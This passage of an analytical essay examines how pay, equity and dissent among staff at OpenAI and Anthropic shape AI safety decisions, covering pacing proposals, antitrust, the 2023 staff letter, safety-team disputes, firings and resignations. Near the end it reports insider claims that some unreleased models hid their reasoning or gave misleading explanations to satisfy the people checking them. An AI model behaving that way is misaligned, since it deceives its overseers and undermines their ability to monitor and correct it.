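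Amodei wants to slow American companies while denying China advanced chips. The New Indian Express objects to this by citing a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. According to the newspaper, the laggard stops racing if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. A formal model cannot show how Chinese leaders would respond, but this one suggests that Amodei should have given more than a single sentence to sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with them. Early responses to his plan were discouraging. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development, and President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

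### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Even if American companies trusted one another, they might break the law by agreeing to slow down. Two people told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed on a break in development, according to The Irish Times. The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, restricts agreements between competitors that limit trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on cooperative research offers only partial protection, so the firm thinks government involvement and perhaps new legislation would be important.

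Amodei also says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. He asked for an antitrust waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits on their pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that the companies should stop pretending they needed the law suspended so they could "form a cartel". Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies were also doubtful (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

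The invented game shows why they have a point. Even if H is zero and a disaster would not hurt the companies, both earn 10 by going slowly together and only 8 by racing. The companies would want the same agreement whether they feared a disaster or just wanted to compete less, so a regulator could not tell their motive from the agreement. Customers, though, might wait longer and pay more for better models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that established companies can afford new safety rules more easily than smaller rivals can.

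A joint slowdown could still be a good idea, because an agreement can raise profits and save lives at the same time. The potential for higher profits is a reason for the government to set the terms, or at least to limit any waiver to specific safety measures and bar discussion of prices and customers. Companies could also get some of the assurance they need without an agreement if each let outside evaluators verify its behavior.

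As Wright points out, OpenAI and Anthropic can each slow down alone without government permission, yet both have continued to train more powerful models. Fear of antitrust law may explain why they have not agreed to slow down together, but it cannot explain the pace each chooses on its own.

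## Which way do staff's own pay and convictions push them?

Employees of AI companies also gain when their company grows quickly, because much of their pay is a stake in the company. At the end of September 2026, holders of Anthropic's stock options had paper gains of $119 billion, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Their options let them buy shares at a fixed price, on average $2.91, far below the $83 at which Anthropic listed in November.

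Outsiders have only estimates of how evenly staff share this wealth. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees might each own at least $1 million before tax. Reuters could not verify either figure. Staff outside research can share in the wealth too. In 2024 Anthropic advertised a job managing calendars and expense claims, and told applicants that equity would be a major part of the pay.

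### How equity works

A company grants an employee shares or options, which vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes a schedule common among technology companies, in which a quarter vests after one year and the rest gradually over the next three. An employee who leaves generally keeps what has vested and loses the remainder.

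Staff at a company that isn't listed on a stock exchange usually can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale to investors. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. OpenAI let people sell only shares they had held for at least two years. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) reported that the company bought back about $7 billion more with its own money in 2026. Managers decide when to hold these sales and who may take part, so staff depend on them to turn shares into cash.

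When a company lists its shares, a lock-up agreement normally stops staff from selling all of theirs at once. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and will let them sell another 35% after its annual results. After that, most must commit in advance to the number of shares, the price and the date, and many must then wait 60 days before selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. One purpose of this rule is to let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more freely, which could also help safety discussions. But the rule also leaves an employee who sees an alarming test result exposed to the share price while deciding whether to speak up.

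Vesting rewards people for staying in their jobs. A lock-up also covers former employees, so it doesn't reward staying, but it gives everyone a reason to care about the share price for longer.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company has options to buy 80,000 shares at $2 each. The shares now trade at $80, and after two years half her options have vested. The table shows what she would have, before tax, if she left now or stayed until the rest vested.

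| What happens | Vested options | Options still to vest | Loss compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays and the price stays at $80 | $3.12 million | $3.12 million | – |
| She stays and a delayed launch lowers the price to $72 | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | $640,000 |
| She leaves and the price stays at $80 | $3.12 million | $0 | $3.12 million |
| She leaves and the price falls to $72 | $2.8 million | $0 | $3.44 million |

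Leaving costs her nearly five times as much as a delay that takes 10% off the share price. Her equity therefore discourages resignation much more than it discourages asking for caution, unless asking might get her fired. If she thought asking carried a 10% chance of dismissal, it would cost her an expected $312,000. A public warning could also lower the value of all her colleagues' shares, and they might resent it.

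### The staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The board controlled the company on behalf of a nonprofit and had a duty to put the mission of building AI that benefits humanity ahead of investors' returns.

OpenAI staff were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, who planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*.

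By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter against the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other accounts give 95%. The signatories threatened to join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Greg Brockman unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Altman returned late on Tuesday, and The Information reported that the share sale was back on track.

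Staff used their enormous power that week to bring back a chief executive whom the board distrusted. This suggests that employees with power will not always favour caution, but it is an imperfect test because staff did not face a plain choice between safety and speed. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, the directors had lost trust in Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. A later investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

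### Why did nearly everyone sign?

Money clearly mattered to some employees. One told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Investors had the same interest, and Fortune's reporter (2023) understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the employees' open letter.

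But carrying out the threat could have cost the signatories a lot of money. Wccftech reported that Microsoft had only verbally offered to match their pay, and that one employee doubted it would compensate them for their lost equity. Signing made financial sense mainly for people who expected the board to give way. A former employee later called the threat "sort of a bluff". Money is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 97% of staff signed, probably including most of the newest, who had little or nothing to sell.

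There is some evidence that staff were loyal to Altman. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, reported that some signatories held visas tied to their jobs, and saw their willingness to sign as showing how much loyalty he inspired. But they would have risked their visas only by quitting, and they believed Microsoft had jobs for them.

Distrust of the board explains more. The signatories wrote that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", and complained that the board had replaced the interim chief executive within two days. A person could share this view without admiring Altman. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, apparently did not sign the letter but called on the board to resign, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

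Staff also feared the company would collapse. In the letter, which DailyAI reproduced, they claimed the board had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A director could defend that position, since a nonprofit set up to protect humanity should be willing to close a dangerous company. But an employee worried about safety could reply that closing OpenAI would send most of its researchers to Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no authority over them.

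Fear of collapse seems the best single explanation, because it can explain why people who disagreed about Altman both signed. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had helped to remove Altman, signed the letter, said he regretted his part and promised to help reunite the company. But a collapse would also have destroyed many employees' equity, so it is impossible to tell from the signatures alone whether they wanted to save their workplace or their money. Some also told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. Only 23 people were still holding out by Monday night, so a refusal would have been easy to notice.

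The directors and the staff both appealed to the mission, but the staff's ability to leave together settled the dispute. Transformer noted that Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe, all known for their concern about safety, also appeared not to have signed the staff letter. By mid-May 2024, these three and Leike had left OpenAI, which had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak.

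### Silence in exchange for shares

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and threatened to withhold their vested equity if they refused to sign or broke the agreement. Kokotajlo refused, and said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company. CoinGeek put the equity he might lose at $1.7 million.

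OpenAI's threat applied to pay that people had already earned, unlike ordinary vesting, which withholds pay that an employee has not yet earned. The threat gave those with the most shares the strongest reason to keep quiet. Vox read hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reported a pattern of high-pressure tactics to get former employees to sign.

Altman said he had not known about the provision and promised to scrap it. In May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, even if they had refused to sign. It also released them from the duty not to criticise the company, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise them.

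The change came after public criticism, and by then some people had presumably signed and stayed quiet. Such a clause would be even more powerful today because an employee could lose far more by defying it. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when Kokotajlo left and $852 billion in 2026.

### Convictions, wealth and giving

Many people join AI companies partly for the mission, which gives them a reason to object when they think managers have abandoned it. An OpenAI investor told Curi (*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, 2026) that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Those researchers are scarce enough to get favourable vesting schedules, and a rival may replace some of the equity they give up by leaving, so resigning can cost them much less than it would cost the researcher in the table.

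But a sense of mission does not always make people want to slow down. An employee who accepts Amodei's case for staying at the frontier, or who expects AI to cure diseases, could sincerely oppose a pause even if she owned no shares.

Wealth can make dissent easier, because a person who has already received $30 million can afford to lose a salary. But the cost of leaving may grow along with an employee's wealth. About $73 billion of the $119 billion in gains on Anthropic's options had vested by the end of September, and people still had to stay to earn the remaining $46 billion or so. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that people rarely leave Anthropic, because they know what it would cost them, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*. Low turnover could also mean that people enjoy their work or believe in it.

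Much of this wealth was also still on paper in November 2026. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported that some had been able to sell in April at $25.91 a share. That sale gave them money they could use to leave, but at less than a third of the listing price. Their colleagues may have concluded that they would make more by keeping their shares.

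Many employees plan to give some of their wealth away. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion more from the company. The seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity, but Anthropic's prospectus describes these promises as voluntary and revocable. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company in September, has also pledged to donate his equity.

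Someone who has pledged shares to charity is less likely to oppose a delay out of greed, but still has a reason to care about the share price, because the value of the gift depends on it. If the researcher in the example pledged 10,000 shares and her employer added three for each, a charity would receive 40,000. A fall from $80 to $72 would cost the charity $320,000. Someone who expects the money to save lives may find that loss harder to accept than losing money of her own.

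### How many staff want to slow down?

Petitions are a poor way to tell which way pay and convictions push staff. About 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter, while only an estimated 3.3% signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI. These figures are hard to compare because the earlier letter concerned everyone's job and spread through a much smaller company over a few days.

An anonymous survey of a random sample would give a better answer, but only if most people replied. If 30% replied and 60% of them wanted to slow down, the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 88%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. The survey should also ask how much vested and unvested equity people have. If those with more equity were less willing to slow down, that would suggest pay was influencing their views, although people who believe most strongly in the company may also keep the most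 shares.

### What kind of shared goal does equity create?

Equity gives managers and staff a shared interest in the company's value, which none of them can raise alone. In that respect, equity is closer to Sherif's superordinate goals than a mission statement is. But the company's value is not the same as safety, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm own no shares in the company.

Suppose the researcher works at the invented company where the safety lead wants six more weeks of testing, and that it has 2.5 billion shares. The delay would cost $200 million in profit, or 8 cents a share, which comes to $6,400 on her 80,000 options. It would also save the company an expected $50 million, because the company would bear a tenth of the damage that testing would prevent. That saving is worth 2 cents a share, or $1,600 to her. Her equity therefore gives her the same incentive to launch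 as the company has, since the delay would cost each of them four times what it saves. The other $450 million of avoided damage would have fallen on outsiders, so preventing it adds nothing to the value of her options.

Few people would endanger strangers for a net gain of $4,800. She would have more reason to worry if investors saw the delay as a sign that the company was falling behind. A 10% fall in the share price would cost her $640,000, and shares can fall nearly that much in a day, as Anthropic's did when they dropped 8.5% on their second day of trading.

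How long an employee must hold her shares also matters. If she can sell soon after a launch, she may profit from the excitement and leave later owners to bear the losses from an accident. A longer lock-up would make her care more about harm that emerges slowly, but only to the extent that the company eventually pays for it.

If the company had to pay for all the damage it caused, the delay would save it an expected $500 million. That would be worth $16,000 to her, more than the $6,400 the delay cost her. With the same options and beliefs, she would now gain financially from waiting. Laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause could therefore influence staff as well as executives, through the equity they already own.

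## What happens when staff object or resign?

An employee who thinks her company is taking too much risk can object, resign or keep quiet. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains how customers and members choose between these responses when an organisation gets worse. He called leaving "exit" and objecting "voice". A resignation shows managers that someone is unhappy, but they learn why only if someone speaks up.

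Hirschman was puzzled that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them for freight, since economists would normally expect competition to improve a bad service. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks instead of complaining. The railways could afford to lose them because public money covered the lost revenue.

Voice takes effort and can bring punishment. In Hirschman's account, people use it when they think they have a fair chance of changing something, or when they have nowhere better to go. Managers listen harder to an employee who could easily get a good job elsewhere, but that employee has less reason to spend months arguing with them.

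Loyalty, which Hirschman used to mean attachment to the organisation, delays exit. A loyal researcher with a better offer stays for a while, hoping things will improve, and staying gives her a reason to speak up. Managers then have time to correct a mistake before their best critics leave.

Without that delay, an organisation can lose many of its critics when leaving is easy. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 would openly oppose a risky launch. If 50 of them resign and the company hires 50 typical replacements, about five of the new hires would also object. The company would then have about 55 critics, 45% fewer than before, after replacing only 5% of its staff.

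Hirschman also noticed that some harms continue to affect people after they leave. A researcher who resigns, unlike a customer who gives up a bad brand of car, can still be harmed by the model her former colleagues are building. He thought this gave people a reason to stay and stop things from getting worse, or to keep arguing from outside if they did leave.

But he also distrusted this argument for staying. Hardly any of the officials in President Johnson's government who privately doubted the Vietnam War resigned in protest. Each could tell himself that he did more good inside, and this excuse became more convincing as the war got worse. Amodei's case for staying at the frontier applies similar reasoning to a whole company.

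### The channels for objecting

Staff at frontier developers can raise a concern with a manager, argue about it on the company's messaging system, write a proposal for senior leaders or, sometimes, report it anonymously. OpenAI promised a whistleblower hotline in March 2024, when an outside investigation of Altman's conduct ended. The Washington Post reported, as Transformer noted, that the investigation had given employees no way to share information confidentially. Later that year Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its safety framework.

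Such hotlines are more useful to an employee who has seen someone break a rule than to one who thinks the rules are too weak or that the company should not train its next model at all. They also give her no power over the decision, whereas the miners' committees could close part of a mine.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team had much better access to the company's leaders than an anonymous caller. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", for use over four years.

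People often remember this as a promise of 20% of all OpenAI's computing power, which could be much more. If a company had 100,000 chips when it made the promise and 400,000 a year later, 20% of the original number would be 20,000 chips, or 5% of the new total, while 20% of the new total would be 80,000. A manager and a researcher could both believe in the promise and still disagree by 60,000 chips about what it required.

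Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received the promised share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to confirm or refute this.

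Altman and Brockman replied that they needed to "keep elevating" OpenAI's safety work. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they also said that they did not know when new models would be safe enough to release, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. Their assurance covered release dates, but much of Leike's complaint was about resources. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team on 17 May and said it was integrating the team's work across its research.

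Most research teams want more chips than they get, and OpenAI's leaders may have sincerely thought the chips would do more good elsewhere. But chips that one team uses are unavailable to another, so this was distributive bargaining between people who professed the same goal. Leike had seniority and a public promise on his side, but no way to enforce the promise except to leave.

Many of Leike's colleagues left too. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly fired. Only three of the ten people who contributed to a December 2023 Superalignment announcement, excluding administrative and communications staff, were still there by mid-May. Not all of those who left gave safety as their reason, but the effect still resembles the one Hirschman described. Leike also had a good alternative, and joined Anthropic within weeks.

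### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers who had often raised safety concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They were Tomek Korbak, who worked on the safety team, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on alignment.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR's investigators worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Balesni had spent the summer promoting a safety agreement between rival companies, and said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Both men had access to influential people and talked to outsiders as part of their work.

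The three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees on 8 October, denying that they had mishandled information. They said that Korbak had believed he was following company policy during an investigation whose rules OpenAI was still writing, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They warned that former colleagues no longer knew what they could safely discuss with outside experts, The Financial Express reported. They also asked OpenAI to make sure people could keep monitoring its most advanced models.

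OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in their letter. It said the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. It did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

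The two accounts conflict most directly over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the rules that applied in August, without revealing anything about the three people or its models.

### What the leak investigation found

A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, later reported how the investigation began. The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model on 1 September, and within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face inquiry.

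OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and fired them. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that their use of Signal, which the company had not approved, was one reason for the firings but not the only one. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice. All three denied giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denied being The Information's source.

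The explanation Wang says she received is particularly hard to follow. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI has also cited a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

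Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and wants staff to challenge their companies more, thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext. He points out that the reasons were weak and differed from person to person, although the meetings took place at the same time. That is suspicious, but a leak investigation covering several people's phones and accounts could easily find a different violation by each person. Even Balesni said that part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation, along with paranoia and too little sleep.

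No public evidence shows that any of the three gave secrets to Greenblatt, that he passed any to a journalist, or that managers fired the three for their views on safety. The disappearing messages make it harder to prove or disprove the accusations against the researchers. It is also possible that they broke a rule but that OpenAI would have forgiven a less troublesome employee for doing the same. To test this, an independent reviewer would have to compare them with staff who broke the same rules but had never raised objections.

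Whatever the motive, colleagues knew that three people had raised concerns and lost their jobs, but they could not see the evidence against them. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute and was reporting what others had said, so this is weak evidence of how widespread the fear was. But it fits Fox's account of distrust, since employees who see security staff searching phones may well become more guarded.

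OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, both formerly of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI therefore had more than two years to define the difference between consulting experts and leaking secrets clearly enough for its safety staff to agree on it.

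Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it didn't pull back completely. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a trial in which METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### Leaving to found a safer company

Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* recounts that Dario Amodei and Anthropic's other founders thought OpenAI was putting market share ahead of safety. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with a few colleagues and co-founded Anthropic the following year. In a friendly announcement of his departure, OpenAI said the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

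The new company eventually became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, and each company's leaders could point to the other as a reason to hurry. A resignation over commercial pressure had therefore added to that pressure. This may matter for safety because, in Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors' model of an AI race, extra teams can raise the chance of disaster.

Anthropic may still have made the industry safer overall, through safety research and practices that others copied. Nobody can observe what would have happened if its founders had stayed at OpenAI. Google was already building large models, so OpenAI would have had a strong rival anyway. But the founders would have been at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board needed allies among the staff and found very few, though nobody knows whether they would have sided with the board.

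Anthropic also gave later dissenters at OpenAI another place to work. OpenAI staff therefore have more leverage when they threaten to leave, but it is also easier for critics to leave instead of continuing to argue with the company. Amodei is now in the position he once objected to, as a chief executive whose employees worry that he is moving too fast.

### The effects of the 2024 resignations

Most of those who left OpenAI in 2024 didn't start a rival, and several criticised the company when they left. Leike urged it to become "safety-first", and Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence in it.

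The one clear effect of the resignations was that OpenAI abandoned its threat to people's vested equity. It did so after Kokotajlo refused to sign the company's exit agreement and journalists published the terms. The cause is fairly easy to trace because the company was responding to a complaint about a specific clause.

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's public criticism, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. The timing suggests a response, but the cause is less certain than for the previous change. OpenAI announced at the same time that it had begun training its next major model, and it may have set up the committee for that reason anyway. Korbak, Balesni and Wang addressed their letter to this committee more than two years later.

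OpenAI also kept growing without them. Investors reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, about fifteen times its value when Kokotajlo left, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). It might have done even better if the researchers had stayed, but investors evidently did not see their departure as a serious failing. The Nigerian railways could likewise carry on after losing their most demanding customers.

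### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years at OpenAI, then four months at Anthropic, working on pretraining. He had moved because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety. Before resigning, he told his bosses about his concerns and considered a safety role, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. But he decided that even safety work at Anthropic would make him "complicit in the race".

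In a post that received more than 115 million views by the next day, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but had convinced themselves that they must get there first because nobody else would be as responsible.

Coxon did not claim that Anthropic had broken its promises. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with its rivals. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also thought people at Anthropic were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped them justify going ahead.

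Coxon's Anthropic shares would have begun to vest after six months, but he left two months before then and lost all of them. He kept his shares in OpenAI. On 9 November he told an audience at Stanford University that they were "blood money" but that he liked money, and people mocked him for it online. A few days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, The Standard reported. He made a real sacrifice in September, though he had a financial cushion that most people his age would not. The OpenAI shares make his criticism more credible in one way, because he was attacking a company whose success would have made him richer.

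Neither company immediately answered a request for comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Two senior researchers at Anthropic responded in support of Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI much more capable than people. Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that the most senior employees were the most worried. Both posts appear in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

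These replies are the best evidence that the resignation changed something, because both men were explicitly answering Coxon. Hirschman's 1970 book mostly described exit as weakening voice. In 1993 he wrote that the two could also work together, because seeing thousands of people flee East Germany in 1989 had moved others to protest at home. Coxon's resignation seems to have had a similar effect on at least two colleagues.

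Larger events also followed, but their link to the post is weaker. Four days after it, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, so some leaders were already considering the idea. The public attention may have affected when Amodei published the essay or how strongly he worded it.

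Altman said soon afterwards that it would be unwise for OpenAI to list its shares in 2026, and gave safety as the main reason. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), an article on the aftermath in the Israeli newspaper Globes, left open whether Coxon had caused the delay or only prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned. The second seems more likely, because the day after Coxon resigned, Nolan was already reporting that OpenAI's listing had slipped towards the following year.

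Coxon then took his case to politicians. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify on 5 October at a hearing on proposed AI safeguards, and the big companies were also sending representatives. By November he believed that only political action would slow the companies down.

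### David Robinson

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in early October. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that its failures were becoming more dangerous as its models improved. He argued that OpenAI needed to get much closer to perfection the first time, and that this was not happening "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

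Robinson described his colleagues as clever, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, and he did not blame them. If he is right, hiring better people would not solve the problem, because the launch schedule leaves even good people too little time to be careful.

A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The reply addressed the kind of failure Robinson had described, but the spokesperson did not say OpenAI would launch less often.

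OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra earlier that week, before Robinson's essay appeared, so the essay cannot have caused that decision. In November, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI described a new system called Control Room, which lets staff see what its models are doing inside the company and stop them quickly. The system addresses part of Robinson's complaint, but the summer's break-ins gave OpenAI strong reasons to build it whether or not he resigned. No public evidence links any change at OpenAI to his resignation.

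### The dispute over unreleased models

Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that staff had doubts about unreleased models, partly over monitoring. Her sources said some of these models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. Some insiders thought researchers would find a solution, but those who wanted to stop training were not convinced.

Mills's anonymous sources included people outside the companies, so their number can't be used to estimate what share of staff agree with them. Their general worry about speed is easier to believe than their claims about particular models, because Hubinger and Marks had expressed much the same worry under their own names. After October's dismissals, employees had an obvious reason to avoid being named, though Mills does not say this was why they spoke anonymously.

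Both companies responded by describing their own caution. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more time for security. Neither reply, as Mills reported it, addressed the employees' complaint that executives had lost touch with the danger.

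One proposal was that companies keep their best models to themselves and sell products made with the models' help. This would reduce the risk of criminals misusing a model. It might also cost them less than it appears, because the companies could still earn money from a model's work and use it to build the next one.

Some politicians took the employees' side. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public deserved to hear from them directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time that day, in premarket trading, but the timing alone doesn't show that the report caused the drop.

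### How the labour theories fare

These cases are a biased sample because outsiders hear mostly about the arguments that staff lost. A safety lead who persuades her manager to delay a launch does not usually resign or call a journalist. Readers can learn from these cases how objections fail and what happens next, but not how often objections succeed.

Unitarists can explain some of what happened. If OpenAI's rules on talking to outside experts were unclear, better communication might have saved three people's jobs. Coxon's resignation is much harder for them to explain. He had not seen Anthropic break its word, and he agreed with its leaders that AI might kill everyone, but he still thought the company was acting irresponsibly. He disagreed with them about whether Anthropic's haste made the world safer, so a unitarist could call this a factual dispute that more evidence might resolve. But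 he had discussed his concerns with his bosses and still left.

Pluralists predicted that appeals to the mission would fail when caution was expensive and staff had no agreed way to influence the decision. That is almost exactly what happened in the Superalignment dispute. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delayed pretraining are harder for pluralists to explain, because both companies accepted a commercial cost though no rule required it. Pluralists would be proved wrong if companies made such sacrifices unprompted, but both companies acted after months of public alarm and pressure from their own staff.

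The free-market prediction that a reckless company will suffer when good people leave does worse, since OpenAI became many times more valuable after losing much of its safety staff. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, later took customers from OpenAI, and a supporter could call that a delayed penalty. But those customers chose Anthropic for its good products, which gave OpenAI a reason to move faster rather than more carefully. The employees who spoke to Mills also stayed and complained, although many of them could presumably have found work elsewhere. Their unvested shares may help explain why they stayed.

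Neo-pluralists expect scarce, highly paid staff to have more power, and these researchers did have some. They could reach board members, change jobs within weeks and attract worldwide attention by resigning. But this power gave them no say in how many chips safety research received or whether their company trained its next model.

Radicals would point to how the dissenters' demands changed. In 2024 Leike wanted more of OpenAI's computing power for his team. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon said outside its headquarters that it was "insane" that profit-making companies were building this technology at all. Fox thought bargaining inside a firm never reaches that sort of question, and Coxon raised it in public only after he had left.

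## When has collective pressure from staff moved an AI company?

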